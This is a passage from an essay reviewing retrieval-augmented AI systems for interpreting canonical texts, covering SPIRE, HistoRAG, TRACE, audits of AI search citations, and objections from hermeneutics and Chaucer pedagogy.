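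The order of plain RAG and no retrieval also changes within the paper. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, scored the same 100 questions, and in the main results their scores, like the experts', were higher for no retrieval than for plain RAG. In an appendix, with the same model writing the answers, their scores were higher for plain RAG, by 3.87 to 2.87 and by 3.79 to 2.72. Pan and colleagues describe the ranking of systems as preserved. SPIRE does stay first, but the order below it changes. They report no human scores for the appendix comparison. The finding that plain RAG is worse than no retrieval therefore deserves little weight until someone repeats it with a properly tuned baseline.

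SPIRE's lead should also be treated with some caution, because Pan and colleagues built the system, the benchmark and the comparison. Outsiders who want to repeat the work must first obtain the source texts, which the team can't redistribute. The experts didn't know which system wrote which answer, but only SPIRE regularly quoted the original language with a translation, so its essays were probably easy to recognise.

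### Which parts of SPIRE matter

Pan and colleagues also ran ablations, removing SPIRE's components one at a time. These tests avoid the problem of weak baselines because they compare SPIRE with versions of itself.

| Version of SPIRE | Evidence recall |
|---|---|
| Complete | 44.3% |
| Without Annotating, Comparing, Referring or Sampling (one at a time) | 39.1% to 42.0% |
| Without the community tier | 33.5% |
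| Without the cluster tier | 32.5% |
| Local tier only | 28.5% |
| Without Illustrating | 27.8% |

Most of the gain in recall came from searching more widely and then searching again. Illustrating matters so much because it produces the claims that guide the second search. Once a draft includes a claim about Cicero's view of law, the system can look for passages that bear on it. Scholars also often find out what evidence they lack by trying to write the argument down.

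The four agents that sort and check the passages each added only two to five points to recall, but they may do more for the essays. Removing any one of them lowered GPT-5.4's average essay score from 3.44 to between 3.06 and 3.18, although Qwen3.5's fell only from 4.01 to between 3.91 and 3.98. The ablations give good support for a second search guided by a draft, but much weaker support for Unsworth's list as the right way to divide the work.

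Because of all this, SPIRE used about 505,000 tokens and took more than four minutes per question, while plain RAG used roughly 36,000 tokens and took under a minute and a half.

### The right passage and a doubtful reading

Even perfect recall would not show that an essay's interpretation was right. Scholars who disagree about the *Republic* cite many of the same passages, including 592b on the city in heaven, so an essay on either side could match an opponent's citations almost perfectly. A scholar whose new interpretation relied on passages that others had neglected would score badly against any earlier paper. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure tests the alignment of evidence, not whether an interpretation is unique.

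One of their own examples shows the difficulty. In Cicero's *De Divinatione*, Quintus defends divination and Marcus attacks it. SPIRE's essay claims that Marcus relies on a distinction between correlation and causation that Quintus "systematically blurs". As evidence it quotes Quintus (1.30) insisting that signs do not cause events and only announce them. The quotation is relevant, and Pan and colleagues present the passage as a strength of the system, but in that sentence Quintus draws the distinction that the essay says he blurs. He might still blur it elsewhere, but then the essay needs to quote him doing so. Checking that the quoted Latin appears at the cited place would not reveal this problem.

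SPIRE's essays were also only slightly closer to the papers' published findings than the essays written from memory, with embedding similarity scores of 0.818 and 0.810.

Like Humanitext, SPIRE relies on the model's training for modern scholarly debate. Its corpora contain primary texts, and the Latin ones come from The Latin Library, a free website. Some of the Chinese works comment on earlier ones, but the essays can't cite modern articles about the texts.

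The experts found another kind of error in SPIRE's answer to a question about parallels between Epictetus and classical Chinese philosophy. Specialists in Chinese philosophy use "classical" for thinkers who lived before the Qin dynasty, such as Confucius and Mencius, but SPIRE cited Confucians of the Song and Yuan dynasties, more than a thousand years later. Pan and colleagues attribute the error to the model's parametric knowledge, which conflates the periods, and suggest a search that takes historical period into account.

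### Leaving the choice to the historian

HistoRAG already has a search of that kind. Its builders, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, object to agents on principle, because an agent decides what to search for, which results to prefer and how to frame the synthesis, and historians can't contest decisions they don't see. They would let agents format references or find duplicate documents, but they think a person who is accountable for the result should decide which sources matter and what those sources mean.

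Their system follows a distinction from nineteenth-century German historical method between *Heuristik*, the finding of sources, and interpretation. In the version for *Der Spiegel*, each has its own tab. The historian first describes a topic, such as West German media coverage of automation between 1950 and 1970, then reads the results and accepts, rejects or flags them. Sources move to the second tab only when the historian sends them there. The historian then asks the actual question, such as how the assessment of automation changed over the period.

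Standard RAG uses the same query to find notes and to answer the question from them. "What does Hamlet mean by 'too too solid flesh'?" is a reasonable question to answer from a set of notes, but it doesn't describe well which notes to collect. A search for "textual variants and editors' notes on Hamlet's first soliloquy" would probably find more of them, and wouldn't repeat the disputed word "solid".

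HistoRAG also sets quotas by date. The historian divides the period into windows, and the system takes the same number of chunks from each. Thirty years in five-year windows, with 20 chunks per window, gives 120 chunks. Without quotas, a query in modern terms matches recent texts best because vocabulary changes over time. Interest in a topic also rises and falls, so chunks from a few years of heavy coverage can fill the top of the results.

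A language model then scores each chunk from 1 to 10 against criteria the historian wrote. It must give its reasons, with evidence from the text, before the score. It scores each chunk separately because, in early trials, models that received several at once ranked them against each other and ignored the criteria. A historian can read the reasons and overrule the score, and a colleague with different interests can write different criteria.

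### What the *Spiegel* tests found

To test for changes in vocabulary, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann searched the whole collection with terms from three decades. In the 1950s, writers called a computer an *Elektronenhirn* (electronic brain). By the 1970s, they used *Computer* and *EDV* (short for electronic data processing). The search with 1970s terms returned 50 chunks, 72% of them from the 1970s and none from the 1950s, so a historian who used only those terms would have missed the start of the debate.

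Adding more words didn't solve the problem. Results from a query that combined all three vocabularies looked balanced by decade, but only 4.2% of them came from 1950 to 1954, although those years make up 10.9% of the collection. Quotas guarantee the balance but lower the similarity of the results. The articles that the windows brought in had an average similarity of 0.703, compared with 0.753 for the ones they displaced. These tests establish that the skew exists, but not that historians reach better conclusions from the balanced set.

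The correlation of 0.275 between similarity and judged relevance comes from a much smaller sample, 120 chunks of readers' letters. The model gave 87.5% of them a relevance score of 8 or more, and the similarity scores were also close together. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann say that this clustering probably lowers the correlation, so they treat the figure as support for their distinction rather than as a precise estimate. For example, a 1956 text in which workers shout that the "rationalisers" must go ranked in the bottom quarter for similarity because its vocabulary differed from the query's. The model still gave it 9 for relevance because it describes older workers' fear of losing their jobs to automatic machinery.

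The judging model has its own weaknesses. Four models ranked 30 letters in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.96, but one of them never scored below 5, even for letters it described as irrelevant. Keeping every letter scored above 7 would therefore produce a different collection with each model, so Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann recommend percentiles instead. Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right, since they learned from similar text. If a model is biased towards the popular reading of a passage, it may score the notes that support that reading as more relevant. Someone who reads the criteria and the written reasons can spot such a bias more easily.

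Once the historian has chosen the sources, a model writes about them. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann call the results *Zwischentexte*, or intermediate texts, and treat them as proposals for the historian to check. Several models, given 65 readers' letters, proposed that the public mood about automation had turned in 1964. An earlier study had placed the height of the anxiety in the late 1970s. The team traced one of the supporting quotations to its source and found it accurate, but in the full letter the reader complained that the magazine's coverage was stirring up panic while an interview in it played the danger down. The 1964 date remains an untested hypothesis.

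The models were less reliable with the word *Rationalisierung*, which they took to mean automation or job losses, as a modern reader would. Readers in the 1950s also associated it with the rationalisation movement of the Weimar Republic. The letters alone didn't explain that history, so the models used the familiar meaning, even though every source was from the right period and a historian had approved the collection.

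### How well agents judge relevance

Neither team has compared its design with the other's. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann have not run a user study yet, so nobody knows whether the extra steps help working historians or only slow them down. The closest thing to an outside check is in *TRACE*, where Bian, Puren and Cafiero (2026) tested several designs on 1,752 questions about French parliamentary debates and newspapers from 1887.

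Ordinary similarity search found 73.4% of the relevant documents in its top ten. Two systems that add a network of linked entities did about the same, at 73.7% and 72.7%. Two existing agent systems did worse, at 38.5% and 58.6%, and the team's own agent system, TRACE, reached 85.6%. The existing agent systems don't rank their documents, so Bian and colleagues listed the documents in the order the systems found them, which puts those systems at some disadvantage. This team too built the system that scored highest. Still, the wide spread among the agent systems suggests that agents help only when they are designed for the collection.

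TRACE's largest gain, 8.9 percentage points, came from breaking each question into parts and aiming each part at one set of sources, either the debates or the newspapers. The system also limits results separately for each set, much like HistoRAG's quotas. A single limit on the whole collection would let the larger set crowd out the smaller.

Bian and colleagues then looked at the documents TRACE had missed. The agent had found 36.8% of them but judged them irrelevant, slightly more than the 36.5% it never found. This supports Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann's worry about hidden decisions, because someone who sees only the final list can't tell that the agent found a good source and rejected it.

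Bian and colleagues plan to address this with a compromise that they have not yet tested. Historians would approve or revise the division of the question, inspect the documents that the agent had put on hold, and adjust the final selection. This way, they would review a few decisions where errors have serious consequences, without having to read every result.

The best arrangement also depends on who is asking. A historian who will spend a year on automation has time to review 120 chunks. A student with a question about one line of *Hamlet* has no reason to read 120 notes and can't weigh Wilson's theory of the misprint against Bevington's theory of revision. Realistically, either an agent has to choose for the student when the question is asked, or a scholar has to set the rules in advance.

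### From a news archive to a commentary tradition

Quotas are the part of HistoRAG that a scholar could most easily set in advance for canonical texts. Commentary has the same two distortions as the magazine. A student might ask whether Hamlet is depressed, but A. C. Bradley called the same condition melancholy in 1904, so a search for the modern word would favour recent writing. There is also far more criticism now, so the last few decades could fill every place in the prompt. Quotas by period would keep some places for Bradley and earlier critics.

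Quotas by school would help when traditions disagree about a passage. For *tat tvam asi* in the *Chandogya Upanishad*, a builder could reserve places among the retrieved passages for both Advaita and Madhva's rival school, so the student would see both readings even if one school had published more online. Quotas would also limit the effect of copying, because ten notes that repeat one commentator could fill only the places reserved for that commentator's school.

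But a school is harder to assign than a date. Every issue of *Der Spiegel* has its date printed on it, whereas someone has to decide which school a critic belongs to, and many critics belong to several or to none. Bevington changed his mind about which text of *Hamlet* to follow, so a single label for him would be wrong for some of his work. A language model could assign the labels, but that would bring back the kind of hidden decision that HistoRAG was meant to expose.

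Old commentary also has a different standing from old journalism. A letter from 1952 is good evidence of what its writer feared in 1952, even if the writer was wrong about computers. A note on *Hamlet* is a claim about the play, and later discoveries can undermine it. No copy of the First Quarto came to light until 1823, so eighteenth-century editors who chose between "solid" and "sallied" lacked one of the three early texts. Their views belong in an answer about how people have read the line, but should count for much less in an answer about which word Shakespeare wrote.

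The size of each quota is also a judgement. Equal shares can make a view with two defenders look as strong as one with two hundred. Shares in proportion to the number of publications would restore the crowding that quotas were supposed to prevent. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann let the historian change the windows or switch them off, which works because the historian knows why they are there. A general reader would need the answer to state how widely scholars hold each view, which can't be inferred from the number of retrieved passages because the quotas set that number.

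Quotas may be unnecessary for questions about a single line. Commentaries attach their notes to passages, so a system with a reliable table of line numbers could collect every note on the line about Hamlet's flesh without similarity search. A few dozen short notes would fit easily into a current model's prompt. Quotas become useful for broader questions, such as what *Hamlet* is about. The criticism on that question runs to thousands of books and articles, and the system has to leave out nearly all of it.

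## The case for open web search, and the risk that it repeats popular readings

No team is likely to load all the criticism of *Hamlet* into a fixed collection, and many canonical texts have no such collection. Open web retrieval avoids this limit by sending the question to a general search engine, which can return any page it has indexed. It is also the form of retrieval readers are most likely to encounter, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all include web search.

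### What the open web adds

A web search covers far more than a curator could. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI engines on 4,706 queries. One of the five was AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its links. On average, 53% of the sites that the Overviews drew on were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% were missing from the top hundred.

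For canonical texts, some of those extra pages are scholarship. Bevington's textual introduction and the Folger editors' notes, for example, are free online, and open-access journals keep adding more. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 queries to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Academic sites such as ScienceDirect, Nature and MDPI received 14.6% of the citations to the 25 sites that the engines cited most. But the queries concerned politics, health and the environment, and researchers in the sciences probably publish more of their work free to read than literary critics do.

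The web is also current. In 2024, papyrologists published previously unknown lines from two lost plays of Euripides, which a corpus of Greek tragedy assembled the year before can't contain. Kirsten and colleagues tried trending searches on a version of GPT-4o that could search the web but didn't have to, and one answer, generated without a search, described the boxer Ricky Hatton as alive when he had just died. Interpretations of Euripides change more slowly than the news, so being current is a smaller advantage here than breadth.

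Finally, open web search doesn't require anyone to choose the sources in advance. Humanitext users can't search an ancient author's texts until the team has added them. Curators can also be partial. The collection of one monk's lectures contained Advaita's interpretation of *tat tvam asi*, whereas a web search can also find interpretations by followers of Madhva.

### How a search can favour the popular reading

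A page that web search can reach is still no use if the search engine ranks it two-hundredth. In the popular reading of Robert Frost's "The Road Not Taken", for example, the poem praises a nonconformist who chose the less travelled road. Many critics think Frost is gently mocking his speaker, who admits that the two roads were worn "really about the same" and then predicts that he will one day claim otherwise.

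A student might type "why is the road less traveled better". This question presupposes the popular reading, and it matches pages that use the same phrase, including those that give it as the poem's title. A critic writing about Frost's irony is more likely to use the real title and discuss the speaker's self-deception. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which rephrasing a query without changing its meaning altered both what RAG systems retrieved and how well they answered. A system can rewrite the student's question before searching, but the paper also cites evidence that rewriting may not remove a retriever's biases.

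Ranking can then widen the gap. Kirsten and colleagues note that search engines order pages mainly by relevance and the authority of the source, citing the 1999 paper on PageRank, Google's original method. Under PageRank, a page scores well when other high-scoring pages link to it. Thousands of teachers may link to a study guide because it is free and easy to read, and each link raises its rank whether or not the guide is right about the poem. Publishers keep many modern commentaries behind paywalls, where a search engine may see only the abstract, and few people link to a commentary their readers can't open.

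Copying makes a common reading look better supported than it is. If five websites paraphrase the same study guide, an answer can cite all five, and a reader will reasonably assume that five people reached the same view independently. Editors look for signs of copying before they count witnesses, as Wilson did with the two quartos of *Hamlet*, but ordinary web ranking has no such check for interpretations.

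Asking for scholarly sources helps, but popularity matters among scholars too. *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025) found that the references chatbots offered most often were already heavily cited, among them Gombrich's *The Story of Art*, with 3,466 citations. Such books are usually sound places to start, but an article that corrects one begins with no citations, so a student may be slow to hear of the correction.

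A search will not necessarily favor the popular reading, because corrections spread the same way. Magazine articles about how everyone misreads Frost are now easy to find. How often a search returns such corrections depends on how many pages carry each reading and how the engine ranks those pages.

### A toy calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 95% of the pages matching a question carry the popular reading and 5% carry a scholarly one. The system draws ten pages at random, each independently of the others. The chance that no scholarly reading appears is

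0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. If 80% of the matching pages carry the popular reading, the chance is 0.80^10, or about 11%. So it matters a great deal whether scholarly pages are merely uncommon or really scarce. In the 95% case, the system would need to draw 45 pages to have a 90% chance of finding even one.

Showing a scholarly disagreement is harder still. If the 5% is split evenly between two rival scholarly readings, the chance that ten pages include both is

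1 − 2(0.975^10) + 0.95^10 ≈ 0.05

so about nineteen answers in twenty would lack at least one side of the dispute.

Real search results are not independent. If the ten results are really two pages, each copied five times, the system has made only two draws, and the chance of missing the scholarly reading rises from 60% to 0.95^2, about 90%. Results are not random either. If the ranking favours pages with many links, and those pages mostly carry the popular reading, that reading will make up more than 95% of the top ten.

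The calculation can also overstate the risk. It assumes that each page gives one reading, but a good encyclopedia article may give three. An engine that favours university websites would also retrieve scholarly pages more often than their share of the web suggests. Researchers have to look at what the engines cite to find out which effect is stronger.

### Which sites AI search cites

Companies don't publish how their engines choose sources, so researchers audit them by submitting many queries and recording the citations. Huang and colleagues used 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of eleven topics. They compared Google's ordinary results with AI Overviews, GPT-4o-mini using web search, and a Grok model using Perplexity's search. A fifth system, GPT-4o-mini without search, was the baseline for the wording of answers.

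| System | Queries with a Wikipedia citation | Encyclopedias and reference sites | Social media and forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, ordinary results | 81% | 11.0% | 13.4% |
| Google AI Overviews | 28% | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with search | 49% | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity with Grok | 58% | 13.1% | 0.0% |

The last two columns give shares of all the sites cited. Wikipedia was the most cited site in every system, which fits the worry that a few popular sources supply most answers. But all three AI systems cited it for fewer queries than ordinary Google did, partly because they list fewer sources or, in the case of AI Overviews, often don't appear at all. Two of the AI systems almost never cited social media, where people readily repeat half-remembered school lessons. Wikipedia is also a poor example of the problem, because its articles on major works often report scholarly disputes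 and cite the scholars.

Kirsten and colleagues measured popularity more directly, by checking whether each site was among the million most visited on the web. For Google's ordinary results, 89% were, compared with 81% to 86% for the five AI engines, so the AI engines cited somewhat less popular sites overall. Among sites in the top million, the median rank was 2,352 for ordinary Google, 5,647 for Perplexity's Sonar and 1,124 for the version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search. That version of GPT-4o therefore took a larger share of its sites from outside the top million than Google did, but the sites it cited within the top million were typically more popular.

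These figures measure how popular a site is, which is a poor guide to how popular its readings are. An essay-help blog with a few hundred visitors counts as obscure even if it repeats the standard account of Frost word for word. The Folger Shakespeare Library's website is well known and has careful textual notes. So an engine could move from famous sites to obscure ones and report more conventional readings.

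The engines also differ in how many citations they give and how concentrated those citations are. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search platforms, using 120 questions about products, technical documentation, news and personal experience. The twenty most cited sites received 20.5% of the citations on one platform and 70.8% on another. Grok averaged 52 citations per question and Qwen between six and seven. In the toy example, the chance of missing the scholarly reading would be 7% with 52 independent pages and about 70% with seven. But Grok often cited the same sites repeatedly, so its 52 citations were equivalent to fewer than 52 independent draws.

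A model may also skip the search. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) reports that when GPT-5 could choose whether to search the web, it did so for only 20.0% of a sample of advice questions, and GPT-4o-mini did so for 3.6%. Newer models have replaced both and may search more. But a chatbot may still not search when it can already give a confident answer about what Frost meant. Its answer then comes from parametric knowledge, including any preference for the popular reading.

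### From ten pages to one answer

In a sample of answers analysed by Huang and colleagues, Wikipedia shaped the content more than a count of citations would suggest. The researchers split the answers into single factual statements and estimated how strongly each cited page supported them. Wikipedia pages scored above the average for the pages cited in the same answer, by 2.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini with search, 5.4 for AI Overviews and 9.6 for Perplexity.

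Pages of under 200 words scored 13 to 18 points below average, but the gap may come more from the scoring method than from the engines. The method gave each page the score of its best-matching chunk, and a long page has more chances of a good match. When the researchers averaged over the chunks instead, the gap almost disappeared. A general bias against short pages would put scholarly notes at a disadvantage, since they are often only a sentence or two long.

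There is better evidence that an AI answer can hide disagreement. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that allowed a yes, a no or a mixed answer, and had a language model classify the responses. Google's ten ordinary results all took the same position on only 16% of the questions. The AI engines gave a mixed answer 26% of the time and otherwise took one side. Someone looking at ten links can see that they conflict. Some of those conflicts may come from snippets that didn't address the question, and a firm answer is right when one side is mistaken. But when a passage is disputed, a plain yes or no doesn't tell the reader about the dispute, which is what they most need to know.

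An engine's answer can also change. AI Overviews first answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later that it does. Across the engines, between 9% and 27% of answers changed category within five minutes, even with the models' randomness at the lowest available setting. An engine could tell one student that Hamlet's flesh is certainly "solid" and another that it is certainly "sullied", without telling either that editors disagree.

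Search can also make answers sound more confident. Huang and colleagues found that words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% less frequent in GPT-4o-mini's answers with search than without it. Some of that confidence is deserved, since hedging is unnecessary once a model has looked up a date, but finding an interpretation on one web page doesn't make it more certain.

Goyal and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how popularity affects which sources an answer uses, although they studied one site rather than the open web. They put 10,000 questions from twenty advice forums to Reddit Answers, a tool that searches Reddit discussions and summarises them, and ran each question three times. They then compared the comments it used with others in the same threads. On a scale from 0 for a thread's lowest-voted comment to 1 for its highest, the median was 0.91 for comments the tool used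 and 0.45 for those it did not use. Comments with a score of zero or less were 5.1% of those in the threads but only 0.53% of those the tool used.

Voters may have been rewarding good advice, in which case the tool was right to follow them. Goyal and colleagues couldn't measure how well each comment answered the question, although their main results held up in tests for that kind of hidden factor. They did show that a second round of selection can favour whatever the first round made visible. A web search followed by a model's choice of sources has the same two rounds, with links and clicks in place of votes.

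They also found that the answers depended heavily on which sources the search retrieved. When Reddit Answers retrieved identical sources in two runs of the same question, its answers were nearly identical in 89.6% of cases for the larger forums. When the sources differed, the answers were nearly identical once in 8,657 pairs. If open web systems behave similarly, a better writing model will do little to help a reader whose search returned ten versions of the same study guide.

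### Pages written by AI

Language models now write some of the pages an engine retrieves. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected 26,266 pages that their four engines had cited, extracted the text of 19,154, and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. It classified about 16% of those pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

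The true share may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news, assuming all of those articles were AI-written. The share could also be lower, because the researchers couldn't extract text from PDFs, the usual format for journal articles, and so left out many of the pages least likely to be machine-made. The queries covered politics, health and the environment, so the percentage may not hold for queries about poems.

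An AI-written page about Frost may be accurate, but a model asked to write a study guide will tend to give the familiar reading, and another model may later retrieve that guide and count it as independent support. Suppose there are 100 matching pages, of which 80 give the popular reading and 20 a scholarly one. If study sites then generate 300 more pages with the popular reading, its share rises from 80% to 95%. The chance that ten random pages include no scholarly reading rises from 11% to 60%, even though scholars haven't changed their views and all 20 scholarly pages are still online.

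Readers will struggle to spot AI-generated pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 pages that Pangram had flagged, and none disclosed the use of AI. Blocking the worst sites would remove few of these pages, because two-thirds of the sites with any AI-generated page in the sample had only one.

### Measuring the risk for canonical texts

Huang and colleagues included 1,000 queries on education and literature and 1,000 on religion, topics close to canonical texts. AI Overviews cited Study.com, a site of lessons for students, for 11% of the education and literature queries, and the question-and-answer site Quora for 21% of the religion queries. Critics of open search worry about sources like these. But the most common words in the literature queries include "wrote", "name" and "summary", which suggests that many people wanted an author's name or a plot summary, and Study.com can provide those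 as well as a scholar can.

In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) wrote fifty questions about Islam for six AI systems. They based their conclusions on the five sets of five questions with complete responses. Answers collected in Australia and the United Kingdom mostly agreed in meaning, but their sources varied noticeably. The systems did best where scholars broadly agree and worse where the schools of Islamic law differ. Many of the questions were general, such as what the Qur'an teaches about patience, and the researchers did not compare popular readings with scholarly ones.

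Neither study records which interpretation an answer gives, and no known audit does so for literary, philosophical or religious texts. The claim that open web search reinforces popular readings of such texts is therefore a plausible inference from how search works and from audits on other subjects, but nobody can yet say how large the effect is.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Before anyone ran a search, specialists would choose perhaps a hundred passages and write down the popular reading of each, along with the readings scholars now defend. The set should include some passages whose popular reading scholars accept, since otherwise a system could score well by rejecting every familiar view. Each question would need two wordings, one in popular terms and one neutral. For Frost, these might be "Why is the road less traveled better?" and "How do critics interpret the end of 'The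 Road Not Taken'?"

The researchers would ask the same model both wordings of each question without search, with open web search, and with a closed corpus that includes commentaries. They would repeat each question on several days because search results change. When Kirsten and colleagues reran their queries after two months, the two sets of pages overlapped by only 18% for AI Overviews and 45% for ordinary Google search.

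Specialists would then record which readings each answer gave and whether it mentioned a dispute, without knowing which system had produced it. They would do the same for every page the system retrieved, counting copies of one source once and flagging pages that a detector judged to be AI-written. Commercial engines often show only the pages they cite, so part of the test would need a system that logs everything it retrieves.

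Comparing the answers with and without search would show whether search makes the model more or less likely to give the popular reading. The coded pages would help explain why. If nearly all of them carry the popular reading, the search needs fixing. If they include the critics' view of Frost and the answer still praises the nonconformist, the model failed to use the scholarship it was given.

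## The case that sources cannot settle an interpretation

The proposed test would mark answers against readings that specialists wrote down beforehand, and sceptics object to treating those readings as the correct answers. They accept that a system can find what critics have written about Frost or *Hamlet*, but they deny that this settles what a work means. Some argue that an interpretation needs an argument, which a citation can't supply. Others point out that scholarship has dominant readings of its own, and some defend popular readings that retrieval is supposed to correct.

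### A citation is not an argument

Citing Wilson for "sullied" shows that he preferred that word. Whether he was right depends on his reasons, which did not persuade Bevington. A reader can settle the date of the First Folio by looking it up, but looking up the meaning of Hamlet's line gives them one scholar's position in a dispute.

Hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, offers a general account of why looking things up is not enough. Its most influential modern work is Hans-Georg Gadamer's *Truth and Method*, published in German in 1960. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900—2002)*, Gadamer saw truth as fundamentally an event that engages and changes people, rather than something they reach by applying criteria from a distance. Readers bring assumptions from their own time, and without these they would have nothing to ask of a text. Gadamer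 calls these assumptions prejudices, without meaning that they are bad, and calls the outlook they make possible a horizon. A reader understands an old text when the reader's horizon meets the text's and the reader's own outlook shifts.

Karl Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* during the Second World War, and the events of his time led him to ask whether Plato's *Republic* was a programme for a totalitarian state. He concluded that it was. A database could list every passage he cited, but a reader today couldn't decide from that list whether to ask the same question of Plato.

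Gadamer also compares interpretation to conversation, and writes that "a genuine conversation is never the one that we wanted to conduct", meaning that speakers follow the subject more than they direct it. A reader should likewise be ready to give up the question they started with. A student who asks why the less travelled road is better has started with a poor question, and a system that finds five pages to answer it helps the student misunderstand the poem.

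Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, applies these ideas to language models. He uses "interpretive misplacement" for the mistake of taking fluent output as the settled meaning when it doesn't state its assumptions, keep defensible alternatives or lead back to the supporting passages. He reserves understanding for people, who belong to a historical tradition and can answer for their judgements, and treats a model's output as only a candidate reading. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann's *Zwischentexte* have the same status, and *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) gives researchers similar advice.

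Defenders of retrieval can accept most of this. Looking up a source settles some questions within an interpretive dispute, such as which word the Second Quarto prints, and a critic who gets these wrong has a weak argument. A good commentary also gives reasons for its verdicts. An answer that includes Wilson's evidence for the misprint lets the student judge it, unlike one that gives only "sullied" and a footnote.

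In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), the American critic E. D. Hirsch argued that an interpretation is a hypothesis about what the author meant, and that evidence can make it more or less probable. If so, sources bear directly on which reading is right. Gadamer didn't think the author's intention fixed the meaning, but he didn't think every reading was acceptable either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer* describes his approach as rejecting subjectivism and relativism, along with any simple method.

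Razeghi's claim that only people can understand a text is harder to answer, but it isn't an objection to retrieval in particular. If it is true, it applies equally to a model answering from memory, whose user has less to check. The objection mainly affects how a model should word its answers. When summarising, a model can easily turn "Jenkins prefers 'sullied' because it suggests contamination" into "The line means that Hamlet feels contaminated", which omits the critic and his reason and presents the interpretation as settled.

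### Dominant readings inside scholarship

The second objection comes from people who edit and teach canonical texts. Sophie Whittle's *Digital Chaucer Pedagogy and Editing* (2025) describes work for C21 Editions, a British and Irish project that investigated whether machines could make scholarly editing faster and more accurate. The project built a prototype digital teaching edition of the *Pardoner's Prologue and Tale* from Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*.

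The Pardoner is a preacher who raises money for the Church and openly tells his fellow pilgrims that he sells false relics. In the *General Prologue*, the narrator says of him, "I trowe he were a geldyng or a mare" ("I believe he was a gelding [a castrated horse] or a mare"). Whittle notes that Harvard's Chaucer website, like many other works, renders the two words as "eunuch" and "homosexual". A retrieval system with a respectable corpus would probably find these scholarly glosses first. But they sort the Pardoner into categories, one of them modern, and newer scholarship questions whether he fits any such category.

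Between May and September 2023, the project interviewed six teachers and held four focus groups with thirteen students, three groups in Britain and one in the United States. The students wanted more than the standard account. Two of them discussed people whom medieval narratives leave out, and one was interested in Buddhist and Jewish parallels to the tale's mysterious Old Man. Another found the Pardoner, as a queer figure, more interesting than the much-admired Knight. A third group wanted feminist readings of Chaucer. Several students were also wary of chatbots, though some teachers had their students compare their own work with a model's.

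Whittle then tried to get material for the edition from chatbots.

| Date | System | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2023 | ChatGPT, version 4 | Summarise gender and sexuality in the tale; list similar stories |
| 4 October 2023 | ChatGPT, version 4 | Write a student activity on terms such as "ioly wenche" |
| 9 October 2023 | Bing Chat | Give the meaning and origin of "ioly wenche" |
| 18 November 2024 | ChatGPT, version 4o | Annotate the tale as a scholarly editor, from an intersectional feminist and queer perspective |
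| 28 November 2024 | Gemini | Discuss two modern adaptations |

"Intersectional" here means attending to how race, gender, class and sexuality combine.

In August 2023, ChatGPT reported that some critics take the Pardoner for a eunuch or a homosexual. It listed his effeminate looks, his closeness to another pilgrim, the Summoner, and his apparent lack of desire for women. Whittle objects that this answer repeats common scholarly themes and keeps trying to classify the Pardoner, without considering how he disturbs the norms of the medieval Church. The answer also omits the Pardoner's boast that he will have "a ioly wenche in euery toun". Some critics think he is bluffing, but an answer about his desire for women should mention the boast.

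By November 2024, version 4o's output quoted the line itself, defined "gelding" as a castrated male and "mare" as a feminised term, and included the claim that the ambiguity "destabilizes fixed notions of gender and sexuality". This was closer to what the students wanted, but Whittle still found the annotations too loosely tied to the text to help a beginner. One linked the Pardoner's description of himself as a "ful vicious man" to colonial expansion without showing how a student could develop the point. Another quoted "Sworn brotherhood in filthee rage and pride" as line 709 of the tale. No such line appears in standard editions of Chaucer, though Whittle doesn't mention this.

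These are single responses to a handful of prompts, and Whittle judged them herself. The first prompt asked for a summary, so a summary of common views was a reasonable reply. Companies have since replaced the models, so her results can't show how current ones handle the line. But the general weakness may remain. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) reports that models often gave a familiar interpretation without reading the wording closely, or settled on one reading where several were possible.

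Whittle proposes teaching students to edit and having them criticise a model's answers inside the edition as part of that training. She doesn't think better prompts are the solution. She would begin with small models built for particular tasks, and she suggests using TEI's statement of responsibility element to record who or what contributed each part of an edition. Students and teachers would help decide how the edition uses AI.

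Whittle's own evidence partly answers the objection. When she criticises ChatGPT for calling "ioly wenche" a positive phrase, she draws on the medievalist Carissa Harris, who has traced how the Old English ancestor of "wench" also covered children, servants and enslaved people. The correction was therefore already available in the scholarship, but ChatGPT didn't use it. The request for similar stories is an even clearer case. ChatGPT offered King Midas, Icarus, "The Monkey's Paw" and "The Tell-Tale Heart", which Whittle criticises as Eurocentric. Yet specialists have long known that the oldest surviving version of the plot, in which robbers kill one another over treasure, is a Buddhist story from India. A system that looked up the standard scholarship on Chaucer's sources could have given a less Eurocentric answer than one that relied on memory, and it would have helped the student who asked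 about Buddhist parallels.

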